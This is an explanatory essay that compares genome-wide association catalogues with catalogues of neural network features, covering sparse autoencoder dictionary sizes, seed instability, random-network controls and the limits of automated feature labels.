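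Peripheral genes can matter more in total because there are so many of them. *Chargaff's second parity rule lies at the origin of additive genetic interactions* gives a ratio of peripheral to core genes of 100 to 1 or more. As an invented example, if 100 core genes each explained 0.1 percent of the variation and 10,000 peripheral genes each explained 0.003 percent, the core genes would explain 10 percent in total and the peripheral genes 30 percent. Most entries in a catalogue for height would then be true, but they would mainly describe how cells are wired in general. *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization* raises the question of what it means to call a single variant a cause when its effect is so slight.

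Traits may also depend on so many variants because many traits combine several processes. Diabetes, for example, depends on fats in the blood, body fat and the cells that produce insulin. Proponents of the omnigenic model tested it on simpler traits in *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*. Even the level of urate in the blood depended on a huge number of variants, so a mixture of processes is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Core genes and pathways still stood out from the background. *Implementing Core Genes and an Omnigenic Model for Behaviour Traits Prediction* reports critics' objections that the model oversimplifies complex traits and that researchers should not look only for core genes.

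The height map falls between these extremes. Its variants are spread over a fifth of the genome, far more than if only a few core genes were involved. But they also cluster near genes known to cause disorders of skeletal growth, so the list does point to the relevant biology. Yengo and colleagues needed smaller samples to identify the relevant pathways than to identify genes and variants, so much of the longer list was unnecessary for finding the broad outline of the mechanism.

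### What the catalogue paid for

Geneticists had been looking in the wrong places, which is the best argument that the catalogue had to come first. Most of the first 54 regions associated with height had not been linked to it before, and what researchers knew about the genes there often gave no reason to suspect a link. Similarly, hardly anyone would have studied IRX3 as a gene for obesity if GWAS had not drawn attention to that part of the genome.

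The catalogue also made prediction possible without any mechanism. A polygenic score adds up a person's variants, each weighted by its estimated effect:

score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here x is the number of copies of a variant (0, 1 or 2) and b is the effect of one copy. With the 12,111 height variants, the score accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, but only about 10 percent among people of African ancestry. The estimated effects are similar in different populations. Yengo and colleagues think the score is less accurate in other populations mainly because its variants are often stand-ins for the causal ones and track them less well there, and because the variants' frequencies differ.

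The evidence that GWAS can help drug development is stronger than early sceptics expected. About one in ten clinical drug programmes ends in approval. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) matched 29,476 pairs of drug target and disease with genetic associations from several sources, including GWAS. They counted a pair as having genetic support if variants linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar one. Programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from the first clinical trials to the market. The benefit was no smaller for variants with small effects or for recent discoveries, which counters the concern that later entries in the catalogue are less useful. Tsepilov and colleagues have since estimated the ratio at 2.76 for support from GWAS.

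Minikel and colleagues acknowledge that researchers discovered most of the genetic support after the drug programmes had begun. Companies are therefore unlikely to have simply worked harder on genetically supported drugs, but the catalogue also did not lead anyone to most of those drugs. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* (2026) gives the example of statins, which doctors already used when GWAS confirmed their target. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that the evidence that genetic support predicts later success is best for diseases caused by a single gene.

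Drugs with genetic support can also have a high success rate even if few of the genes in a catalogue are targets of successful drugs. Two large studies of type 2 diabetes raised the number of associated genes from 217 to 862, but of the 12 drug mechanisms already on the market, the number with genetic support rose only from five to seven. Launched drugs therefore targeted only two of the 645 new genes (0.3 percent), compared with four of the 19 genes (21 percent) that can cause a form of diabetes on their own.

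Entries were most useful when researchers knew which gene was involved. In Minikel and colleagues' data, the success ratio rose with confidence about which gene was responsible, reaching 3.7 for a database of single-gene disorders. Tsepilov and colleagues found that support from a protein-altering variant raised the odds of approval sixfold, compared with about threefold for other variants. This favours a moderate version of the defence. The catalogue was worth building and was useful long before anyone had a full mechanism, but its entries became more useful with each step towards one.

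It is also too early to judge the newest million associations fairly. Where genetic evidence did prompt a drug programme, the average delay from the association was 13 years to the first trial and 21 years to approval.

### What carries over to neural networks

An entry in the GWAS Catalog links a part of the genome to an outcome, such as a DNA letter that is more common in people who weigh more. A feature's label usually links a part of the network to an input, such as texts about bridges. The genetic link is also more likely to be causal. Children inherit their variants more or less at random at conception, so later obesity cannot have caused them. Once researchers have adjusted for ancestry, the most likely explanation is that the variant or one near it affects weight. An untested label provides no similar evidence about how the model uses the feature, so we should expect less of it than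 of an untested GWAS result.

Correlated candidates are a problem in both fields. Features for medicine, emergencies and hospitals will often be active on the same texts, so we should expect many features to look important only because they accompany another one that is. Such features would be poor guides to what the model does with unfamiliar kinds of text, like the height score outside Europe. But the candidates are easier to separate in a network, because an interpretability researcher can ablate one feature without ablating the other two, while a geneticist has to find people who carry one of two neighbouring variants without the other.

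If a network's replies resemble height, with many small influences, then ablating one feature will usually change very little, and the ten most important features will leave most of a reply unexplained. A complete catalogue could even become uninformative. Tsepilov and colleagues found that GWAS now connect 78 percent of protein-coding genes to at least one trait, so finding that a gene affects some trait now tells researchers little. Finding that a feature affects a reply would also tell them little if nearly all features slightly affected nearly every reply. Some behaviours may be more like single-gene disorders, and a short list of features would explain much of those.

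The FTO case shows that both labels and interventions can mislead. Researchers suspected FTO because it was the nearest gene, much as we might label a feature by the common theme of the texts that activate it. Changing FTO's activity in mice then affected their weight, which seemed to confirm the suspicion. Steering a model can give the same false confirmation. If amplifying a "French text" feature makes a model write French, the feature's direction can produce French, but the model may use something else when it answers a French speaker. We should expect some labels to pass a steering test and still be wrong about how the model normally works.

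Neural networks are in some ways much easier to study than human biology. Researchers with a copy of a model can read every weight and activation and experiment on the complete system, whereas Claussnitzer's team had to infer from tissue samples where in the body a variant mattered, then test the idea in isolated cells. Researchers can also run a model on the same prompt again with one thing changed, and apart from tiny rounding errors, any difference in its activations is due to that change. GWAS need millions of people partly because nobody can rerun a person's life with one letter of DNA changed. Interpretability researchers still need statistics when they ask whether an effect holds for other prompts, or when they pick the largest effect out of a million.

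Interventions are also quick. Ablating a feature takes about as long as running the model, and AI agents can now write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results, which removes much of the human labour. Testing each of the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest dictionary on 100 prompts would take 3.4 billion runs, which is expensive but conceivable. Testing every pair of features on a single prompt would take almost 600 trillion runs, so researchers need some theory about which combinations to try, even though each experiment is quick.

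Given these advantages, getting from a catalogue entry to a mechanism should take far less time than it did for FTO. If most features still have labels but no known effects after several more years, the cost of experiments will be a poor excuse. More likely, researchers will not know which experiments would together explain how a network works. Jonas and Kording had this problem even though they had full access to their simulated processor and could disable any transistor.

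Genetic variants can be identified more reliably than neural network features, because a feature comes out of a training run and another run might not produce it. A variant is a letter at a known position, and two laboratories that carefully read the same person's DNA will find the same letter there. The GWAS Catalog is therefore hardly ever wrong about whether a variant exists, although it can be wrong about what the variant does.

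## Whether the number of features is a fact about the network

Researchers choose the size of an SAE's dictionary in advance, so Anthropic's totals of about 1, 4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet don't measure how many features the model has. With a big enough dictionary, an SAE could store a separate entry for every token in its training text, which would rebuild the activations perfectly without explaining them.

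### Looking for the right size

Researchers might still find the right dictionary size by trying several. If a layer used 10,000 features, for example, the reconstruction error might fall until the dictionary had about 10,000 entries and then level off. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling the dictionary size each time.

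| Entries in the dictionary | Features active on an average token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 40 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 44 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 44 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 43 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 |

The error never levels off. The first doubling reduces it by 18 percent and the last by 6 percent. A right size could still exist, but we can't identify it from the error, because rare features contribute little to the average and an SAE could miss thousands of them without leaving a visible kink in the curve.

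Some of the extra entries come from feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's work in 2023. A small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of ordinary characters, while a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and strings that encode plain text. Both lists are reasonable, and the longer one has two more features although the model is the same.

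In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive on some of its own examples because a more specific feature covers them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe an SAE with one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion", where the L feature may be inactive on "lion". Training can favour this because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the direction for L is (0, 1), the rest of what the model represents about lions is (1, 0), and the activations on "lion" are (1, 1). With one feature for each direction, the SAE needs both at 1, for a total activation of 2. If the lion feature's direction is (0.71, 0.71) instead, that feature can reconstruct the activations alone at 1.41. The label "words that start with L" is then inaccurate for the L feature, because the feature is inactive on "lion".

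The same pressure to use few entries at a time can lead an SAE to store combinations of features as single entries. In an example they credit to the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith, Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. An SAE with nine entries can store one for each combination, such as "blue square", and then needs only one active at a time. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, 30 features would become 1,000 combined entries.

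### Complete or indivisible

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature in it divides into simpler ones. If SAEs found such a set, it would make sense to count its members.

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If a feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, adding it reduces the reconstruction error. If the smaller SAE already has that information, the reconstruction now includes it twice and the error goes up. To sort features in bulk, they used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They treated a feature as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for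 the phrase "make sure". The other 879 mostly carried the same information as the original 768. Doubling the dictionary therefore added new information and divided the old information more finely. The split between new and old features depends on the threshold, which they set at 0.7 after looking at the GPT-2 data and at 0.4 for Gemma 2.

They then tested whether features are atomic by training an SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of another SAE. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and rebuilt each direction from about four of them. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E, and the feature for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the labels of these entries, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature out of five options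 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

The meta-SAE accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the pieces did not fully describe the Einstein feature. The meta-SAE also had its own dictionary size and limit on active entries, so there is no more reason to call its entries atoms than those of the original SAE. Still, the two experiments make it hard to believe that there is a correct dictionary size, because small dictionaries omit features and large ones include combinations. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models, with dictionaries far smaller than Anthropic's largest, and they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

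### The same data with a different seed

An SAE's weights start at random values, which depend on a number called the seed. To test how much the seed matters, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

They then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once with the encoder weights, which determine when a feature is active, and once with the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 percent of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

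The share of features without a match fell slowly as more seeds were added. In a set of nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Pooling the nine SAEs would give more than 100,000 different features for the same layer, although each SAE has only 32,768.

Many of the unmatched features made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label had a detection score of 0.87 out of 1, a measure of how well a judge can tell from the label alone which texts activate the feature. The feature's partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. However, features that appeared in more of the SAEs had better label scores on average, so recurrence is some evidence of quality.

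How much SAEs agree depends on their design and training. Older SAEs, which use a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, agreed more than those that keep the *k* largest activations. Earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 had found that they shared more than 90 percent of their features. In Paulo and Belrose's tests on Pythia, agreement fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) applied the same matching rule to SAEs trained on different amounts of data from Gemma 2 2B. With one recent design, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared 2 percent of its features with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. An SAE trained on 50 million tokens shared 29 percent, although it preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two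 SAEs converge on the same features as the data increases, provided that a single best set of features exists and training finds it. Nobody has shown that either condition holds for a language model.

A good reply is that the network may be more definite than the catalogues of its features suggest. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found in 2026 that the features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstructing the activations, and that they cluster in subspaces that do recur across seeds. The different sets of features may be like two surveyors' grids over the same field, whose coordinates differ but can be converted into each other. If most of the instability is of this kind, the subspaces would be facts about the network, but the number of features would still depend on the SAE, which can describe a two-dimensional plane with three directions or with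 twenty.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Labels can score well even on features from networks that have learned nothing, so label scores may not pick out the real features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. They trained SAEs on the original and randomised models and had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each. The same Llama model then used each label to judge whether the words highlighted in a passage activate the feature.

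The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest. As another control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, and the label scores fell to about chance. So the procedure can't produce good labels regardless of what it is given.

A random network still receives real text, which may explain the result. Suppose the activations for some text are the sum of two concept directions, x = 2d₁ + 3d₂. Multiplying by a matrix of random weights, W, gives Wx = 2(Wd₁) + 3(Wd₂). The directions have changed, but the same two concepts are still present in the same amounts, so an SAE could find them. Real networks also contain steps that aren't simple multiplication, but this kind of structure seemed to survive those too in Heap and colleagues' small simulations. An SAE trained on a random network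 may thus accurately detect something in the text, such as the word "bridge", even though the network didn't learn it.

One measurement did separate trained models from randomised ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while most features in randomised models responded to only one token or a few. Heap and colleagues also point to earlier work on chess, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, unlike many concepts in language, may not appear as rare, separate items in the input. So the experiment gives no reason to dismiss the features of trained models, but it does mean that someone could publish a large catalogue with good label scores for a model that has never learned anything. Heap and colleagues' SAEs had about 260,000 entries per layer for the largest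 Pythia model, whether it was trained or randomised.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated each activation by adding about 20 of them together, using some far more often than others. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 entries and the correct number of active features. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly always the most common ones, and the best design recovered 43 percent. Most of the entries in every SAE were therefore wrong, even though the number of entries was right. When all the directions were equally common, the best design recovered 99.9 percent of them.

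Korznikov and colleagues also used real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B, to compare ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points. The restricted SAEs had an average label score of 0.87, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. The restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72 on a test of whether editing features can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing other facts.

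These directions are not entirely random, since each could turn up to 37 degrees from where it started, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the variance explained fell from 85 percent to 58 percent in one design, and the editing score fell to about 0.6 in another, so learned directions are better than random ones. But an SAE can score very high while keeping its directions close to their random starting points, so a high score is weak evidence that the network determined those directions.

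### Explanations as estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Geneticists avoid this mistake by using strict p-value thresholds.

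*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem that is harder to fix. Correcting for the number of tests removes flukes, but it doesn't help if the method has found a strong pattern that was already in the input, or if several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as can happen with circuits.

The paper proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They would report which questions it should answer, what kinds of explanation they considered, how they measured errors and how uncertain the result is. They would also apply the same method to randomised networks. If *b* out of *B* randomised networks score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1), so with 100 randomised networks it can't be lower than about 0.01.

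The paper demonstrates this with probes, which are simple models trained to read some property off a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing would, but on no layer were they significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Other probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M. Much of this geographic information was already in the numbers that represent each token before the first layer. Some of it was lost when those numbers passed through random layers, whereas the last trained layers had significantly more of it than random ones. Comparing the probes only with guessing would have credited the layers with information that was present before the first layer.

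These experiments tested probes, and applying the same procedure to a whole feature catalogue would take further work. Beating a random network is also a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. It shows that training made a difference, but other explanations might beat the random network by just as much. In that case, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits. For a catalogue, researchers could do this by publishing several training runs together and marking which features recur. The paper exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses, which is how many people use catalogues, but a claim about how many features a model has is no longer exploratory.

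### The strong feature hypothesis

In 2024, Lewis Smith argued against the strong feature hypothesis, an assumption behind the hope of counting every feature. The weak version of the hypothesis is that networks represent many concepts as directions in their activations, and there is good evidence for it, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The strong version adds that a network works entirely with such directions and that each one stands for a single concept people can understand. If so, a long enough list of features would completely describe the network.

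One difficulty is that concepts have no standard size. "Chair" might be one concept, or a family that includes armchairs, deckchairs and thrones, each of which can be divided again. So there is no fixed number of simple concepts for the network's features to match.

A computation may also need quantities that mean nothing on their own. A program that repeats a step ten times has to keep count. Someone who saw only the inputs on which the counter was high would struggle to label it, because the counter makes sense only to a person who already understands the program.

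The hypothesis also leaves out knowledge spread through the whole process. Most English speakers say "a big old wooden table", not "a wooden old big table", yet few could state the rule. A network might likewise follow a rule through the combined effect of many small steps, with no single direction representing it. Adding entries to a catalogue of features would not reveal such a rule. Even where there is a direction, finding it may leave much unexplained. If we learn that a model recognises Arabic with an Arabic feature, we still have to find out how that feature gets activated.

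Defenders of SAEs can give up the strong hypothesis and keep the features, because useful units don't have to be unique. Software testers, for example, divide a program's possible inputs into cases that the program ought to treat alike. They can do this in many sensible ways, and any of them saves work as long as the program does treat the inputs within each case alike. Leask and colleagues accordingly advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and pick the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose call an SAE's features a practically useful way to divide the activations.

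That answer is convincing for many purposes. If we want to find a feature that makes a model refuse requests, it hardly matters that another SAE would have divided up refusals differently. The answer works less well for guarantees. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope of listing every feature in a model and then checking, for example, that it will never lie. A list that isn't unique can still reveal a feature for lying. But each training run misses sensible features that other runs find, so it is not very reassuring if one list contains no such feature.

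### What a count can mean

A feature count depends on both the network and the tool, much as the measured length of a coastline depends on the ruler, since a shorter ruler follows more of the small inlets. The count is still informative if we know which tool produced it, and we can compare layers measured with the same one. For example, an SAE of a certain design with 98,304 entries, about 44 of them active on each token, leaves an error of 1.14 on one layer of GPT-2 Small. Nobody has grounds for saying that the layer contains 98,304 features. But if another layer of the same width, with activations of similar size and variety, needed twice as many entries to reach the same error, we would learn something about how the two layers differ.

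Other counts would be more informative than the size of the dictionary. Researchers could count the features that recur across seeds, or those that respond to something an SAE can't find in a randomised copy of the model. Both counts would still depend on the design and size of the SAE, but chance and the structure of the text would be less likely to inflate them. Counting distinct labels would usually give a lower number than counting dictionary entries, because features can share a label. For example, 101 of the 722 hand-labelled features analysed in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) have the label "plural nouns".

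The catalogue of GPT-2 XL is an exception because it lists neurons, and anyone who counts those will get the same answer. The total for Gemma Scope 2 depends on how many SAEs its developers chose to train and how large they made them, and those decisions account for most of the growth between the two catalogues.

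## What a short label says about a neuron or feature

People can't read the activating texts for 34 million features, so language models write most of the labels in large catalogues, and other language models grade them. The grade usually measures how well a label predicts when its neuron or feature is active. A label can score well and still be much too broad, or fit many other features equally well.

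### How language models write and grade labels

OpenAI introduced the basic method in 2023, when it labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the steps:

1. Run the model on 50,000 texts and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the 20 texts that activated the neuron most strongly, and ask for a short description of what it responds to.
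3. Give that label to another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, with texts whose activations it can't see. The simulator predicts the activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Score the label by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The correlation is 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and around 0 when they are no better than noise. Suppose the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0. Predictions of 0, 0, 10 and 0 score 1, because the correlation ignores scale. Predictions of 0, 0, 10 and 10 score 0.58, because the fourth is wrong.

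Most of the GPT-2 XL labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3 percent of the total, had a label that scored at least 0.8, and the average in layer 10 was 0.147. OpenAI also started from random directions in that layer and adjusted each one until GPT-4 could label it well. Those directions averaged 0.718, higher than about 98.5 percent of the neurons. So GPT-4 could write good labels, and much of the difficulty came from the neurons, as the superposition hypothesis would predict. But a direction chosen because it is easy to label isn't necessarily one that the network uses.

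Later researchers made the method cheaper and raised the scores. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce labelled all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They generated 25 candidate labels at a time, kept the one with the best score, and trained a small model to act as the simulator. The process cost about five cents per neuron. Generating many candidates helps because their quality varies widely. For one neuron, a candidate about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB" scored 0.86. On neurons that people had also labelled, the automatic labels averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. The comparison somewhat favours the automatic labels, because Choi and colleagues had selected them for doing well on this kind of score.

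SAE features are inactive on almost every token, so predicting an exact strength for each token uses a lot of computation and yields little information. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced these predictions with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a judge reads the label and a text and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the text. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines the detection score as the share of new texts that the judge gets right. In fuzzing, the judge sees a text with some tokens marked and decides whether the feature is active on those tokens. EleutherAI, the research group behind these methods, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

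Fuzzing and detection scores, which take little compute, agree fairly well with human opinion. Human ratings of 81 of the labels had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with the older simulation score and 0.59 with detection. Scores from different pipelines are harder to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) states in its subtitle that "Pipeline Choices Dominate Autointerpretability Score Variance", so a difference between two catalogues' average scores may come from how their makers ran the test.

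### Why a good detection score can mislead

Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 texts that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. They estimate that a typical feature is active in fewer than one in 10,000 contexts in ordinary text. Balancing the test saves money, but it doesn't show how often a label would wrongly predict that a feature is active in ordinary text.

Suppose a judge who has read a feature's label is right 95 percent of the time, both on texts that activate the feature and on texts that do not. On the balanced test, the judge calls 100 texts active and is right about 95 of them, so the detection score is 0.95. Now suppose the feature is active on 1 percent of ordinary texts, and the judge reads 10,000 of those:

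- The feature is active on 100 texts, and the judge calls 95 of them active.
- The feature is inactive on 9,900 texts, and the judge wrongly calls 5 percent of them active, which is 495.
- The judge therefore calls 95 + 495 = 590 texts active, and 95 ÷ 590 is about 16 percent.

If the feature is active on only one text in 10,000, a million texts yield 95 correct positive calls and 49,995 false ones, so about 0.2 percent of the positive calls are right. Measuring accuracy on ordinary text wouldn't solve the problem, since a judge who called every text inactive would be right 99.99 percent of the time.

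This matters little when an auditor sees that the feature was active and looks up its label, because the label will usually fit the text. It matters more when the auditor finds texts that seem to fit the label and assumes the feature was active on them, because that assumption will usually be wrong. Some of the false alarms may also come from the judge's errors, which the score doesn't separate from those caused by a vague label.

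Small tests make false alarms easy to miss. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* used ten random inactive texts per feature. A judge with a 5 percent error rate would get all ten right about 60 percent of the time.

Random inactive texts are also too easy a test of a label, because they rarely resemble the active ones. Gao and colleagues mention a neuron that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label covering every "stop" scored well. As a made-up example, suppose that one text in 500 contains "stop" and a tenth of those contain one of the two phrases. The label is then wrong for 90 percent of the texts it fits. Yet a sample of 100 random inactive texts has about a five in six chance of containing no "stop", in which case the test would find no false positives.

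Even a very large sample won't reveal the error if the corpus lacks the right counterexamples. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) imagine a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the corpus follows "Hello", the label "Tom" gets a perfect score. They also ran an informal check in which language models turned labels into exact search patterns. About half the labels were almost perfect, and the others were too broad to varying degrees.

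Researchers have begun to use harder tests. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes texts that don't activate the feature being tested but do activate another feature with a similar direction. *SAGE* (2025) has a language model write new sentences from the label, then counts how many activate the feature at least half as strongly as its best known examples. This can show that a plausible label is wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose published label was about web development instructions. Texts written from that label didn't activate the feature, which actually responded to the programming language Dart. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Writing new texts is a good way to find labels that are too broad, but it can't reveal what the label leaves out, so it works best alongside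 detection.

A low detection score can also mislead. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because the texts that activate it have no simple description. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) points out that labels based on activating texts can't show what changes in the model when a feature is suppressed. Finding that out takes an intervention.

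### What the strongest activations leave out

For each GPT-2 XL neuron, OpenAI showed GPT-4 20 texts, or 0.04 percent of the 50,000 it ran. Suppose the "medical emergencies" feature has an activation of 10 on texts about heart attacks, 4 on texts about hospital appointments and 1 on texts that mention a pharmacy. If the labelling model is given the 20 texts with the strongest activations, and the corpus has at least 20 about heart attacks, all 20 will be about heart attacks. The label will fit those texts but miss most of the texts that activate the feature, because appointments and pharmacies come up far more often. Testing the label on another batch of the texts with the strongest activations would not reveal the mistake.

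Paulo and colleagues measured this effect by dividing the texts that activate each feature into ten groups by activation strength. Labels written from the most strongly activating texts were better at ruling out texts that don't activate the feature, but they missed more of the weakly activating ones. On average, they scored lower than labels written from a random sample of activating texts. However, randomly sampled texts may have so little in common that the label becomes vague.

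Weak activations can affect a model's output, even though a feature with an activation of 1 adds only a tenth as much to the residual stream as it does at 10. They are much more common than strong ones, and a small contribution can decide between two words to which the model assigns similar probabilities. Choi and colleagues, who also wrote labels from the texts that activated each neuron most strongly, acknowledge that neurons with a large influence on a particular reply often had activations below the range their labels covered.

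Some newer pipelines take activation strength into account. Dugan and colleagues sample texts from every level of activation, including zero, and ask the judge to sort new texts into the right levels. Yes-or-no tests can't check whether a label describes these levels correctly. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) created 80 artificial features with known rules and gave each one two labels. Both labels identified the same texts as active, but one reversed the order of their activation strengths. Yes-or-no and fuzzing-style scores were higher for the correct label on at most 22 of the 80 features. A score based on rough levels of activation was higher for the correct label on 67, and the paper's own method was on all 80.

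### One label for many features

A label could perfectly predict a feature's activity at every strength and still not identify which feature it belongs to. McCann calls this descriptive collision. Researchers working on feature circuits had labelled 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M by hand, using 235 distinct labels. Of those features, 82.1 percent shared a label with at least one other, and 40.3 percent shared it with at least nine others. The 101 features labelled "plural nouns" came from 18 different combinations of layer and component across the two models.

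McCann measures the loss in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Picking one feature out of *N* takes log₂ *N* bits. If *k* features share a label, someone who has read it still needs log₂ *k* bits to tell them apart. Averaging that remainder over all the features and subtracting it from the total gives the information that the labels convey:

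information conveyed = log₂ N − average of log₂ k

Identifying one of eight features takes 3 bits. If four of the features share the label "plural nouns" and the other four each have their own label, someone who knows the label needs 2 more bits for the first four and none for the others, or 1 bit on average. The labels therefore convey 2 of the 3 bits. For the 722 features, the total is 9.50 bits and an average of 2.85 remain once the label is known, so the labels convey 6.65 bits, or 70 percent. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven features.

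If a catalogue of features doubles in length and its makers keep using the same labels in the same proportions, each label applies to twice as many features. The labels convey as many bits as before, but identifying a single feature takes one more bit.

Detection scores can't reveal the problem, because two features with the same label get the same score if they are active on the same test texts, however different they are elsewhere. McCann therefore proposes, but did not run, a test that produces a discrimination score. For each feature, researchers would find its neighbours, the features whose activity overlaps with it most. They would then collect pairs of texts, one that activates only the feature and one that activates only a neighbour. The judge would read the label and decide which text is more likely to activate the feature. A label that fits both features equally well would score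 about 0.5, the same as guessing. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the test needs 32 pairs per feature, so testing millions of features would be expensive.

McCann also suggests an easier correction, dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share it. That seems too crude. A perfectly accurate "plural nouns" label would score less than 0.01, and its author could avoid the penalty by rewording it slightly for each feature.

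The 82.1 percent figure may not hold for other catalogues, because it comes from one small collection whose most common labels are nearly all about grammar, such as "plural subjects" and "promotes singular verbs". A random sample of features would probably cover more subjects and share fewer labels. The totals are also a little puzzling, because McCann lists 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, with one duplicate, which would leave 746. McCann expects features to share labels even more often when language models write them, but has not measured this. Exact matches could well be rarer among those labels, since the human labels averaged only three words, while Dugan and colleagues allow up to 20. But longer labels can differ in wording without distinguishing the features any better, and counting exact matches would then understate how often labels fail to tell features apart.

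The best reply is that many shared labels are harmless if the catalogue also records where each feature is. A model may pass information about plural nouns through several layers, and each layer's SAE will have its own feature for it. Labelling all of these features "plural nouns" is accurate, and McCann accepts that some such repetition tells us something about the model. Of the 106 labels that appear more than once, 60 appear in more than one layer.

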